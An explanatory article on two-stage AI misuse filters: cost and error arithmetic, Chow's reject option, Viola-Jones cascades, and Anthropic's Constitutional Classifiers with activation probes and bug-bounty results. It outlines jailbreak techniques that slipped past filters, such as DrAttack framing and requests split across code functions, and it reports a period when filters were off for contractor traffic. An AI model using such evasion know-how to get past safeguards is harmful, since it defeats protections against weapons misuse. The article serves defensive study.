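# Small, fast classifiers working alongside large reasoning models

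## Classifiers, reasoning models and the arithmetic of pairing them

Many AI systems split the work of judging requests between two models. A small, fast classifier processes every item and assigns it to one of a few categories, usually "allow" or "flag". A reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, receives only the items that the classifier passes on. AI companies use such pairs to keep chatbots from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and to decide which actions a software agent may take without asking a person. A router is a similar component that picks which of several models answers a request.

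Splitting the work between a classifier and a reasoning model is meant to save money and time. The reasoning model is usually the better judge of a hard case, but running it on every message would be expensive and would make every user wait. A classifier alone is cheap but makes too many mistakes. Pairing them can work well. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first filters against dangerous requests added 23.7% to its computing costs, while the two-stage design that followed adds about 1%. Simple arithmetic shows how such a saving is possible and when a pairing will save nothing.

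### Why one judgement costs more than another

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads a prompt quickly because the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, in a single pass through the network. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass. If each pass takes 20 milliseconds, a model that reads a message and outputs one score, or the one word "unsafe", finishes in 20 milliseconds. A model that first writes 500 tokens of reasoning needs about 500 passes, or about ten seconds.

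A single pass can handle a subtle case if somebody has foreseen it and trained for it, so the better argument for taking those ten seconds to reason is the case that nobody foresaw. In *COGNIT-Guard*, a study of fast filters for Chinese legal and compliance questions, Chen (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. The question is legitimate but full of alarming words. A single-pass model without special training flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions of this sort. After Chen trained the same model on examples from the field, it flagged only 1. However, its accuracy on a broader set of 2,100 safety questions fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, and recovered (to 65.1%) only when Chen mixed 458 rehearsal examples into the training.

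Engineers call a classifier "small" for three different reasons, and it matters which one they mean.

The most familiar is a low number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a prompt filter around a network of 33 million parameters, where large language models have billions. The network turns a prompt into a list of 384 numbers, and a simple statistical classifier turns the list into a probability of harm. On a modest graphics card, the network took 35.3 milliseconds and the fastest classifier they tested added 2.3. They compare this with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta (a separate language model trained to judge whether a request or a response is safe). The gap is narrower than those numbers suggest, because with all the overheads of a running system the filter averaged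 54.9 milliseconds, and the slowest one request in a hundred took about 285.

An operator can also keep the large model but ask it for a one-token verdict instead of lengthy reasoning. All the knowledge in the large model stays available. How much this saves depends on the length of the item. If the model must read a 10,000-token transcript and would have written 300 tokens of reasoning about it, dropping the reasoning removes roughly 3% of the raw computation but nearly all of the wait.

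The activation probe is smaller than either. While a language model runs, it produces long lists of numbers at every layer, its activations, and a probe is a very small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, take as their starting point, the probability of harm at a given token is

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

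Here ψ is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This takes one multiplication per activation, while the main model performs billions of operations on the same token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no additional computation.

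*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims the savings only on the assumption that obtaining the activations takes no extra computation, which holds for a company that already runs the main model and for hardly anyone else. The paper adds that developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, so the probes won't cover a risk the developers overlook. Chen also objects that a probe works with only one particular model, needs that model to read the prompt first, and can't protect a model that a customer reaches only through another company's interface. A stand-alone classifier has none of these restrictions, but it has to read everything a second time.

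### Where the check sits

A check can come before the answer, during it or afterwards. The same classifier can feel instant in one position and slow in another.

If the check comes first, its whole duration adds to the user's wait for the first word, so builders of such filters work to tight time limits. Chen gives 50 milliseconds as a typical limit, and Ahmed and colleagues aim for less than 100. Ten seconds of reasoning before every message would ruin a chatbot, but it might be tolerable before one message in a thousand. Checking first also means that the answer doesn't exist yet and can't be examined. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to put them together. The input to the filter looks like a program, and the question becomes legible only once the model starts to reply.

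Checking the answer while it streams onto the screen avoids this problem. An exchange classifier judges the output together with the input that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues run theirs on the prompt first and then on each new batch of tokens as the main model writes. The user hardly notices if the classifier keeps pace. Rereading the growing text at every check would take a lot of compute, but prompt caching avoids most of this by storing the intermediate results for text the system has already processed, so each check processes only the new tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, with a check after every 50 tokens of the answer, the twenty checks process a total of 30,500 tokens without caching and 2,000 with it. The user may still have read part of a bad answer by the time the classifier flags it.

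A check that runs after the answer has gone out doesn't delay the user, so it can be as slow and thorough as the operator likes. Late checks are useful for suspending accounts and studying new attacks, but they can't undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting the wrong files.

### Thresholds, error rates and rare harm

Most classifiers give each item a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the classifier flags items that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

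Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. None of these rates depends on how common harm is, because each covers only harmful items or only harmless ones. Some operators deliberately set the threshold low enough to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin. This produces more false positives.

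A classifier's recall depends on which harmful items it is tested on. Ahmed and colleagues ran their best classifier on three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). At the default threshold of 0.25, it flagged all 60 prompts that carried a tail of machine-generated noise and all 100 that hid the request in an encoding. It flagged none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that wraps the request in an innocent frame such as a lesson or a research project. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.07 still caught none of the DrAttack prompts, while 0.04 caught 75% and 0.03 caught all 60. But they also report that most DrAttack scores fell between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below even the lowest of these thresholds, so something in the sweep must be wrong. The safer finding is that a classifier with good overall recall missed every DrAttack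 prompt at its default threshold.

An operator usually can't measure the false positive rate on live traffic directly, because nobody has labelled the messages. The operator can instead measure the refusal rate, the share of all traffic that the system blocks. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds this way, choosing the score at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When harmful messages are rare, the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, blocking all of them adds only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the rest comes from harmless messages blocked by mistake.

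Rarity does its real damage to precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. Write π for the share of harmful items in the traffic, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

One of the classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tested had a recall of 94.7% and, by their account, a false positive rate of 5.4%. They report a precision of 93.6%, which is close to what the formula gives when about half the prompts are harmful. A balanced test set is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it gives a very misleading picture of deployment, where harmless messages can far outnumber harmful ones. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the same classifier, with the same two rates, has a precision of about 0.18%. It flags roughly 570 harmless messages for every harmful one it catches.

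Ahmed and colleagues recommend that a production system work as a cascade, handling the confident cases at once and sending those near the threshold to a person or a slower language model.

### Two stages in a row

A cascade is a chain of classifiers in which the first stage uses little compute and checks every item, and a later stage uses more and checks only the items the first one flags. Escalation means passing a flagged item to the next stage instead of blocking it, as a single classifier would. The last stage can be a larger classifier or a reasoning model, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

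Let c₁ be the cost of running stage one on an item, c₂ the cost of running stage two, and e the share of items that stage one escalates. Every item incurs c₁, and a share e of them also incurs c₂, so the average cost per item is

c₁ + e × c₂

The escalated share consists of harmful items that stage one caught and harmless items that it flagged by mistake: e = π r₁ + (1 − π) f₁. When harm is rare, the first term is close to zero and e is approximately f₁. The false positive rate of stage one then largely determines how much work stage two has to do.

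For the error rates, follow one item. The system blocks it only if both stages flag it. A harmful item gets past stage one into stage two with probability r₁, and stage two then flags it with probability r₂. Hence

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

These products are exact as long as r₂ and f₂ are stage two's rates on the items that stage one flagged, not on ordinary traffic. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) gives the same formulas, with the same condition, for any number of stages. For example, ten stages that each keep 99% of the true cases and wrongly pass 30% of the others will together keep about 90% of the true cases and pass about six in a million of the others.

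In an invented two-stage example, 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. The first stage has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it uses 0.01 units of compute per exchange. The second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, and it has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on the exchanges that reach it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges that enter | 100 | 999,900 | |
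| Stage one flags | 98 | 49,995 | 10,000 |
| Stage two flags as well | 93 | 500 | 50,093 |

The cascade catches about 93 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raises about 500 false alarms. It uses about 60,000 units, roughly one seventeenth of the 1,000,000 needed to run stage two on everything. Stage one alone would have caught 98 harmful exchanges, but it would also have blocked about 50,000 harmless ones. Its precision would have been one in 511, compared with about one in six for the cascade.

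Stage one is a poor filter by ordinary standards, but it works well here because it only escalates. If it blocked people directly, the operator would have to cut its false positive rate a hundredfold to get to 500 false alarms, which would also lower its recall. When it only escalates, each false alarm uses one unit of computation and perhaps causes a short delay, and the user need never know. Cunningham and colleagues give this as the reason a weaker model that needs less computation is good enough.

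Stage two cannot recover the two harmful exchanges that stage one missed, so even a flawless stage two would limit the cascade to catching 98. It is therefore sensible to give the first stage a low threshold, accepting many false alarms in return for high recall. There is a limit to how low the threshold should go. If lowering it raises stage one's recall to 99.5% and doubles its false positive rate to 10%, the cascade catches 94.5 harmful exchanges on average, a gain of less than one and a half, while the total cost nearly doubles to 110,000 units. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra one or two exchanges could lead to.

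The condition on r₂ and f₂ is easy to forget, and forgetting it makes a system look better than it is. The harmless exchanges that reach stage two are the unusual ones, such as a chemistry student's homework or a novelist's poisoning scene. Viola and Jones observed the same effect with images, where the examples that pass the early stages are harder than average, so at a given detection rate the later stages have higher false positive rates. Suppose a developer tests the example's stage two on ordinary harmless traffic and finds that it flags 0.1%. Multiplying this by stage one's 5% gives a prediction of 50 false alarms, while the true number in the example is 500.

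The accuracy of the pair also depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. When both must flag an item before the system blocks it, a false alarm by one stage blocks nothing unless the other repeats it, but a miss by either stage lets the item through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that only 23% of errors overlapped between two families of safety classifier, and uses this to argue for chaining them. Low overlap does reduce false alarms, but it helps with misses only if the early stage can pass on items it is unsure about. The paper's system, GuardChain, allows this, since each stage can block an item, allow it or escalate it.

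A cascade costs less than running stage two on everything only if c₁ + e × c₂ is less than c₂, that is, if c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂. In the example, c₁ is far below that limit, and stage two accounts for five sixths of the cost. But stage one can easily account for most of the cost instead. In one experimental cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, stage one cost about a third as much per input as stage two and escalated about 10% of the traffic. By the formula, stage one should then account for 77% of the total, which is the share they report. When stage one dominates the cost, making stage two cheaper or escalating less saves little, and the larger savings come from a cheaper first stage. A probe that reuses the main model's activations is about as cheap as a first stage can get.

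Delay follows the same formula, with times in place of costs, and Chen describes a case where pairing saves little time, if any. The first stage, an older kind of text classifier on an ordinary processor, took 38.9 milliseconds per query. It settled 123 of 130 live test queries (95%) and escalated 7, and the average time was 41.6 milliseconds. The second-stage model, on its accelerator chip, needs only 21.8 milliseconds per query, so on those figures it would be faster alone. However, an escalated query also spent 28.8 milliseconds in transit between the two machines. If every query had to make that trip, the second stage alone would take about 50.6 milliseconds, and the cascade would be about 18% faster. The seven escalated queries took 89.5 milliseconds each, more than twice the average, and with a reasoning model as the second stage, escalated queries would take seconds longer than the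 rest.

### Chow's reject option and the face detector

Both halves of this design are older than language models. The idea that a classifier may decline to decide dates from early research on pattern recognition, and its standard form comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow worked out the best rule for a system that may "reject" an item, leaving it unclassified, and showed how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises.

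*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, and let a wrong decision carry a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, with c below one half. Flagging the item has an expected loss of 1 − p, the probability that it is harmless. Allowing it has an expected loss of p, and rejecting it has a loss of c whether or not it is harmful. To minimize expected loss, the classifier should allow the item when p is below c, flag it when p is above 1 − c, and reject it when p is in between. With c at 0.2, it rejects items with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

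The same rule applies when the classifier escalates items instead of rejecting them, with c as the loss assigned to getting a second opinion. Lowering c widens the band of scores that are escalated, and raising it narrows the band. In misuse filtering, misses and false alarms are rarely equally serious, but the rule is easy to adapt. Suppose a miss has loss m, a false alarm has loss a, and, for simplicity, the second stage is always right. The classifier should then allow an item when its estimated probability of misuse, p, is below c/m and block it outright when p is above 1 − c/a. If a second opinion has a loss of 1, a false alarm 10 and a miss 1,000, the first stage should allow only items scoring below 0.001 and block only those scoring above 0.9. As the loss from a false alarm increases further, the upper threshold approaches 1 and the system approaches a plain cascade, in which the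 first stage never blocks anything.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when p is known exactly, which in practice it never is. This is true but perhaps less damaging than it sounds, because, as the 2020 paper points out, the rule depends only on which side of each limit p falls. With c at 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Scores still have to be roughly right near the limits, and often they aren't. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the items to which it gives a score of 0.8, about 80% are harmful. The scores of Chen's first-stage classifier were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 for the second stage. With errors as large as the first stage's, a limit of 0.001 means very little. In GuardChain, a narrower band means fewer calls to the compute-intensive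 last stage but more harmful prompts missed.

The cascade became famous through face detection. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) set out to find faces in live video on the desktop computers of the day. Their detector slid a small window across the picture at many positions and sizes and checked each window for a face. As in misuse filtering, the targets are rare. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones cite about 50,000 windows in an image and at most a few dozen faces. They argue that when one class is this rare, it may be impossible to build a simple classifier that is accurate, but still quite possible to build one that almost never misses a member of that class. They call the result a "pre-filter". The system can permanently discard any window it labels "not a face",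 while those it labels "face" need further checking.

Their first stage used about 60 processor instructions to check two simple patterns of light and dark, one comparing the eye region with the cheeks below. With its threshold set low, it kept all the faces in the validation data and wrongly passed 40% of everything else (50% in the 2004 version of the paper). Another 37 stages followed, each trained on what the earlier ones had failed to remove. The full detector had more than 6,000 features, but on a test set with 75 million windows it evaluated an average of ten per window, and it ran about 15 times faster than an earlier detector by Rowley and colleagues. That earlier system is a closer precedent for today's two-stage filters, because it already used a fast, less accurate network to find candidates and a slow, accurate one to check them.

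Viola and Jones also tested how much accuracy the cascade lost. They trained one classifier with 200 features and a cascade of ten classifiers with 20 features each, using the same examples. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly ten times faster.

Faces don't change in response to a face detector, so its detection rate on one set of photographs is a fair guide to its rate on the next set. But people who attack a chatbot rewrite their prompts until something gets through, so the r₁ that a company measured for its misuse filter on last month's attacks may be little help in predicting next month's. For example, the classifier that missed all 60 DrAttack prompts had a recall of 95.9% on its ordinary test set.

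## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its misuse filters with such persistent attackers in mind. The filters are meant to stop the company's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that work across a whole class of harmful requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the reason for this focus is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs detailed, correct answers at nearly all of them but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of a good answer, the novice would get all ten right only 0.6% of the time. Real attackers can try again, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why Anthropic's tests count how many questions from a fixed list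 a single attack can get the model to answer.

### The first version

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to filter prompts and another to filter the model's answers. The output classifier read only the answer, and at every token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off mid-sentence. Both classifiers were language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned for this task.

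The training data came from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what they should block, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless exchanges to reduce false positives.

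Because the rules are plain text, the company can change a classifier's behaviour by editing them and generating new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a case from 2026, in which the company wrote more detailed exceptions for benign biology into the constitution used for Claude Fable 5, one of its newer models. After retraining, the classifier now flags many fewer harmless requests than it did at the model's launch.

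Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get its 2025 prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to sell.

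For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. The classifiers reduced the share of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks that worked against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic later used that last figure as the baseline for its progress, but it represents a difference of only about 19 conversations out of 5,000 between a guarded and an unguarded model. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the method that this difference was not statistically significant. The classifier also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader constitution from the prototype, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

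Anthropic also prompted a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as a classifier in three ways, one of which had it reason step by step before giving a verdict. The trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks than any of these, refused less real traffic and cost less. The task suited the smaller model unusually well because people had written the rules in advance and generated training data for every category.

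In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By the company's account, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer counted and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the system had withstood two months of attacks by invited participants before it was broken in less than a week in this more open contest.

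### Judging the answer together with the question

Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that passed both filters, because neither filter examined the prompt and the answer together. These attacks also made the model less accurate. On a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored only 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues asked the questions using two of the attacks. The gap between the two lower scores worried them because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

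Reading both the question and the answer helps because an answer's meaning often depends on the question. "Yes, double the amount and leave it overnight" may be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous. A filter that reads only the answer must either allow that sentence whatever the prompt was, or block harmless uses of it too.

The exchange classifier from the previous section solves this. Cunningham and colleagues didn't have to train a new one, because the existing input classifier worked when they kept running it over the answer. But it was larger than the output filter it replaced, so the safeguards used 50% more computation than before.

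To compare the old and new designs, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the old pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, so the rate per attempt fell by about half. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took a reported average of 27 hours to find, while one of the 2 worked on all eight and took 100 hours.

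### Putting a smaller classifier in front

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. They trained the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and the first stage is an internal model about a third of that size. Both stages output a score without writing out any reasoning. The first stage checks for attempted misuse, whereas the first stage of OpenAI's comparable system checks whether the text is about a particular topic.

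The team set the stage-two threshold so that stage two, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat. They set the stage-one threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's own collection, and accepted the resulting false alarms. About 10% of traffic then went on to stage two.

If stage two uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the compute formula from the previous section gives an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, 77% of which goes to stage one. The cascade should therefore use 43% as much compute as running stage two on every exchange, a 2.3-fold reduction.

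Anthropic reports a much larger saving over the earlier exchange classifier, a factor of 5.4, but most of it doesn't come from the cascade. The new stage two alone needs only about a third of the old exchange classifier's computation, thanks to an updated model and a better-optimised pipeline. Dividing 5.4 by 3 leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself. This is somewhat below the 2.3 that the formula predicts, but the gap may mean little because "approximately one-third" is a rounded figure. An operator who copied only the two-stage design could expect to cut computation by about half.

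Most of the remaining cost was in stage one, so that was the next thing to replace.

### The activation probe

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built starts with a logit, which is the linear score from the previous section, z = w · ψ + b, before the function σ turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and a negative logit means "harmless" is the more likely label. The list ψ contains the activations from every layer of the model, joined end to end. This probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the team's test set, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

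During training, the score at each token is an average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging matters because the system judges an answer while it is still streaming, and one flag is enough to stop it. Without averaging, a brief spike in the score at any token could stop a harmless answer. If the logit is −4 and jumps to +10 on one odd token, the unsmoothed score would indicate near-certain harm, while the 16-token average would rise only to about −3.1. Real harm usually lasts longer than a word, so it raises the average more. Windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens did worse. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It gives older tokens progressively less weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

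The labels pose a harder problem. Each training example is a whole exchange with one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same innocent question about laboratory equipment, after which one continues as homework and the other turns to weapons. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the opening low in the weapons exchange and high in the homework exchange. The probe would minimise the total penalty by giving the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although it is harmless in both exchanges. In live use, such a probe would either interrupt innocent conversations or need a threshold so high that it missed harmful ones.

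Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving the tokens unequal weights in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The loss for an exchange is

L = Σ vₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  with  vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the exchange's label and ℓ is the standard log loss, which is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The weights vₜ come from a softmax, so they add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens the probe scores highest. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on those tokens. When τ is near zero, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring token, and when τ is very large, all tokens count nearly equally. The team used τ = 1.

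A simplified harmful exchange might have two positions, an innocent opening with a score of −4 and a later passage with a score of +2. The penalty is about 4.02 at the opening and 0.13 at the later passage. A plain average gives a loss of 2.07, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the opening's score up. With softmax weights, the opening counts for only 0.25% and the loss is 0.14, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

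The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. In a harmless exchange with 999 positions scored −4 and one scored +2, a plain average would give the +2 position a thousandth of the weight, while the softmax gives it about 29%. This is appropriate, since in live use that one position would have ended the conversation. If a harmful exchange gets low scores throughout, the weights still add up to 1, so training still raises the scores, mostly at the positions where they were already highest.

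Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with their output classifier in 2025. They scored each point in an answer by the highest probability reached so far. This suits streaming, but it made training unstable because only the top-scoring token could be adjusted. They therefore began training with ordinary scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum. Cunningham and colleagues tried both the running maximum and the gradual shift on their probe, but the smoothed softmax version let fewer attacks through than either.

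As for the cost, they work through an example with a large open model, for which they assume 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

An external classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion in total. That is around 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The probe also needed only a quarter of the available exchanges for training, and more data did not improve it.

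The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get weapons information out of Claude. With every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe caught more of the attacks than the cascade's old first stage and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It also flagged more benign scientific requests than either of them, which is tolerable because the first stage only escalates exchanges to the next stage.

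Two features of this test make the probe look better than it is. The attackers had written their prompts against other systems and weren't trying to get past a probe. The team also cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini had trouble with long inputs.

### Combining the two scores

The most useful finding about the probe is that its errors differ from those of an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from the two external classifiers were more alike than those from the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped clearly more attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers, which takes far more compute, helped only modestly.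 The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it reported results on, so the gains are probably a little overstated. However, equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier did nearly as well as the best weights.

Anthropic suggests that an attacker can mislead a model's final output more easily than its internal activations, which would be another advantage of probes. This may be right, but the test on old attacks can't show whether it is, and only participants in the final round of testing have attacked a system with a probe.

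The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts these pieces together. The probe runs on every exchange while Claude writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the system computes

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the cutoff for blocking were zero (the real value isn't public). If the probe gave an exchange a logit of +3 and the classifier gave it −2, the combined score would be +0.75, and the system would stop the answer even though the classifier alone would have let it through. With +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the score would be −0.7 and the answer would continue. In the plain cascade of the previous section, the first stage's score had no effect once it had escalated an item. Here the probe's score still has more than half the weight, so the system catches some attacks that the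 external classifier would have missed, but only if the probe escalates them.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", in which nobody acts on the system's decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it read. It is unknown how many of the refusals would have been correct. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, including harmful ones.

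They give no measurements of delay. For the 94.5% of exchanges that never leave the probe, it should be negligible.

### Testing the comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, listed in the order they built them. The cost column covers only the safeguards and is scaled so that the old pair of filters equals 100. A "serious finding" is a high-risk vulnerability as defined above.

| System | Relative cost | Serious findings | Attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
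|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are consistent with each other. If the probe uses no extra compute and 5.5% of exchanges reach a classifier that uses 1 unit, the average is 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, which matches the drop from 27.8% to 3.5%. The claim that the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude is also plausible, since 3.5% of the first version's 23.7% is 0.8%, though the 3.5% and 23.7% come from different models.

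The paper also reports a hundredfold saving over running the Haiku classifier on everything, but that figure comes from the test on collected attacks. At the production system's escalation rate, the saving is 18-fold.

The robustness figures are much weaker evidence because they rest on so few findings. The systems in the last two rows had six findings between them, and the final system received about 26% of their combined attempts. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the final one would still have a 51% chance of ending up with one finding or none, so the apparent improvement from 0.0088 to 0.0051 could easily be luck. The halving between the first row and the second is also uncertain, since a split at least that favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by luck about a quarter of the time.

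Pooling the results gives stronger evidence. The three systems that read the prompt and the answer together had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old filters. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in this direction only 4 or 5% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence because it treats attempts as independent, even though one person may send many variations of the same idea. There is therefore reasonable evidence that exchange classifiers are harder to break than the filters they replaced, but almost none that the final system is harder to break than the cascade before it. Anthropic can fairly say that it reduced the computation required by a factor of eight without any sign of making the system less safe.

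The test conditions also changed. Before the last two rounds, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions and their grading criteria. Cunningham and colleagues found that the samples improved the submissions. The later systems may therefore have faced better attacks, in which case the raw rates understate the progress.

The paper also points out that the one serious finding against the final system took 30 hours, longer than the first finding against any of the other three systems. But this is a single finding, and a system with 13 findings has more chances for one of them to come quickly.

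A finding of "no universal jailbreak" depends on who did the testing. No paid participant found one for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak after an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

The final system refuses slightly more exchanges than the cascade it replaced, 0.05% compared with 0.036%. The probe may be the cause, because it tends to flag benign science and its score now counts for more than half of the final decision. The difference may also be due to timing, since the two rates come from different periods of traffic. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is relative to the 0.38% rate from 2025. Relative to the company's own rebuilt version of the old filters, which refused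 0.073% of exchanges, the drop is 32%.

### Eleven months without the filters

All of these rates describe traffic that passed through the classifiers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that a large body of traffic did not. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers, paid by Anthropic, converse with its models and rate the answers. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

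The cause was a flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers would have caught reached a reviewer. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers, and Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

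Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the workers had typed during the period. By Constantin's account, it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate exercises in attacking the model. Sixty-two is small compared with 133 million, but the review's miss rate is unknown, and it came too late to withhold any answer. If it read only the human side of each conversation, as the description suggests, it also had the weakness that exchange classifiers were built to remove.

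Counting the flags might have revealed the gap much sooner. At the refusal rates in the table, between 0.036% and 0.073%, 133 million ordinary exchanges would produce roughly 50,000 to 100,000 flags, but these platforms produced none.

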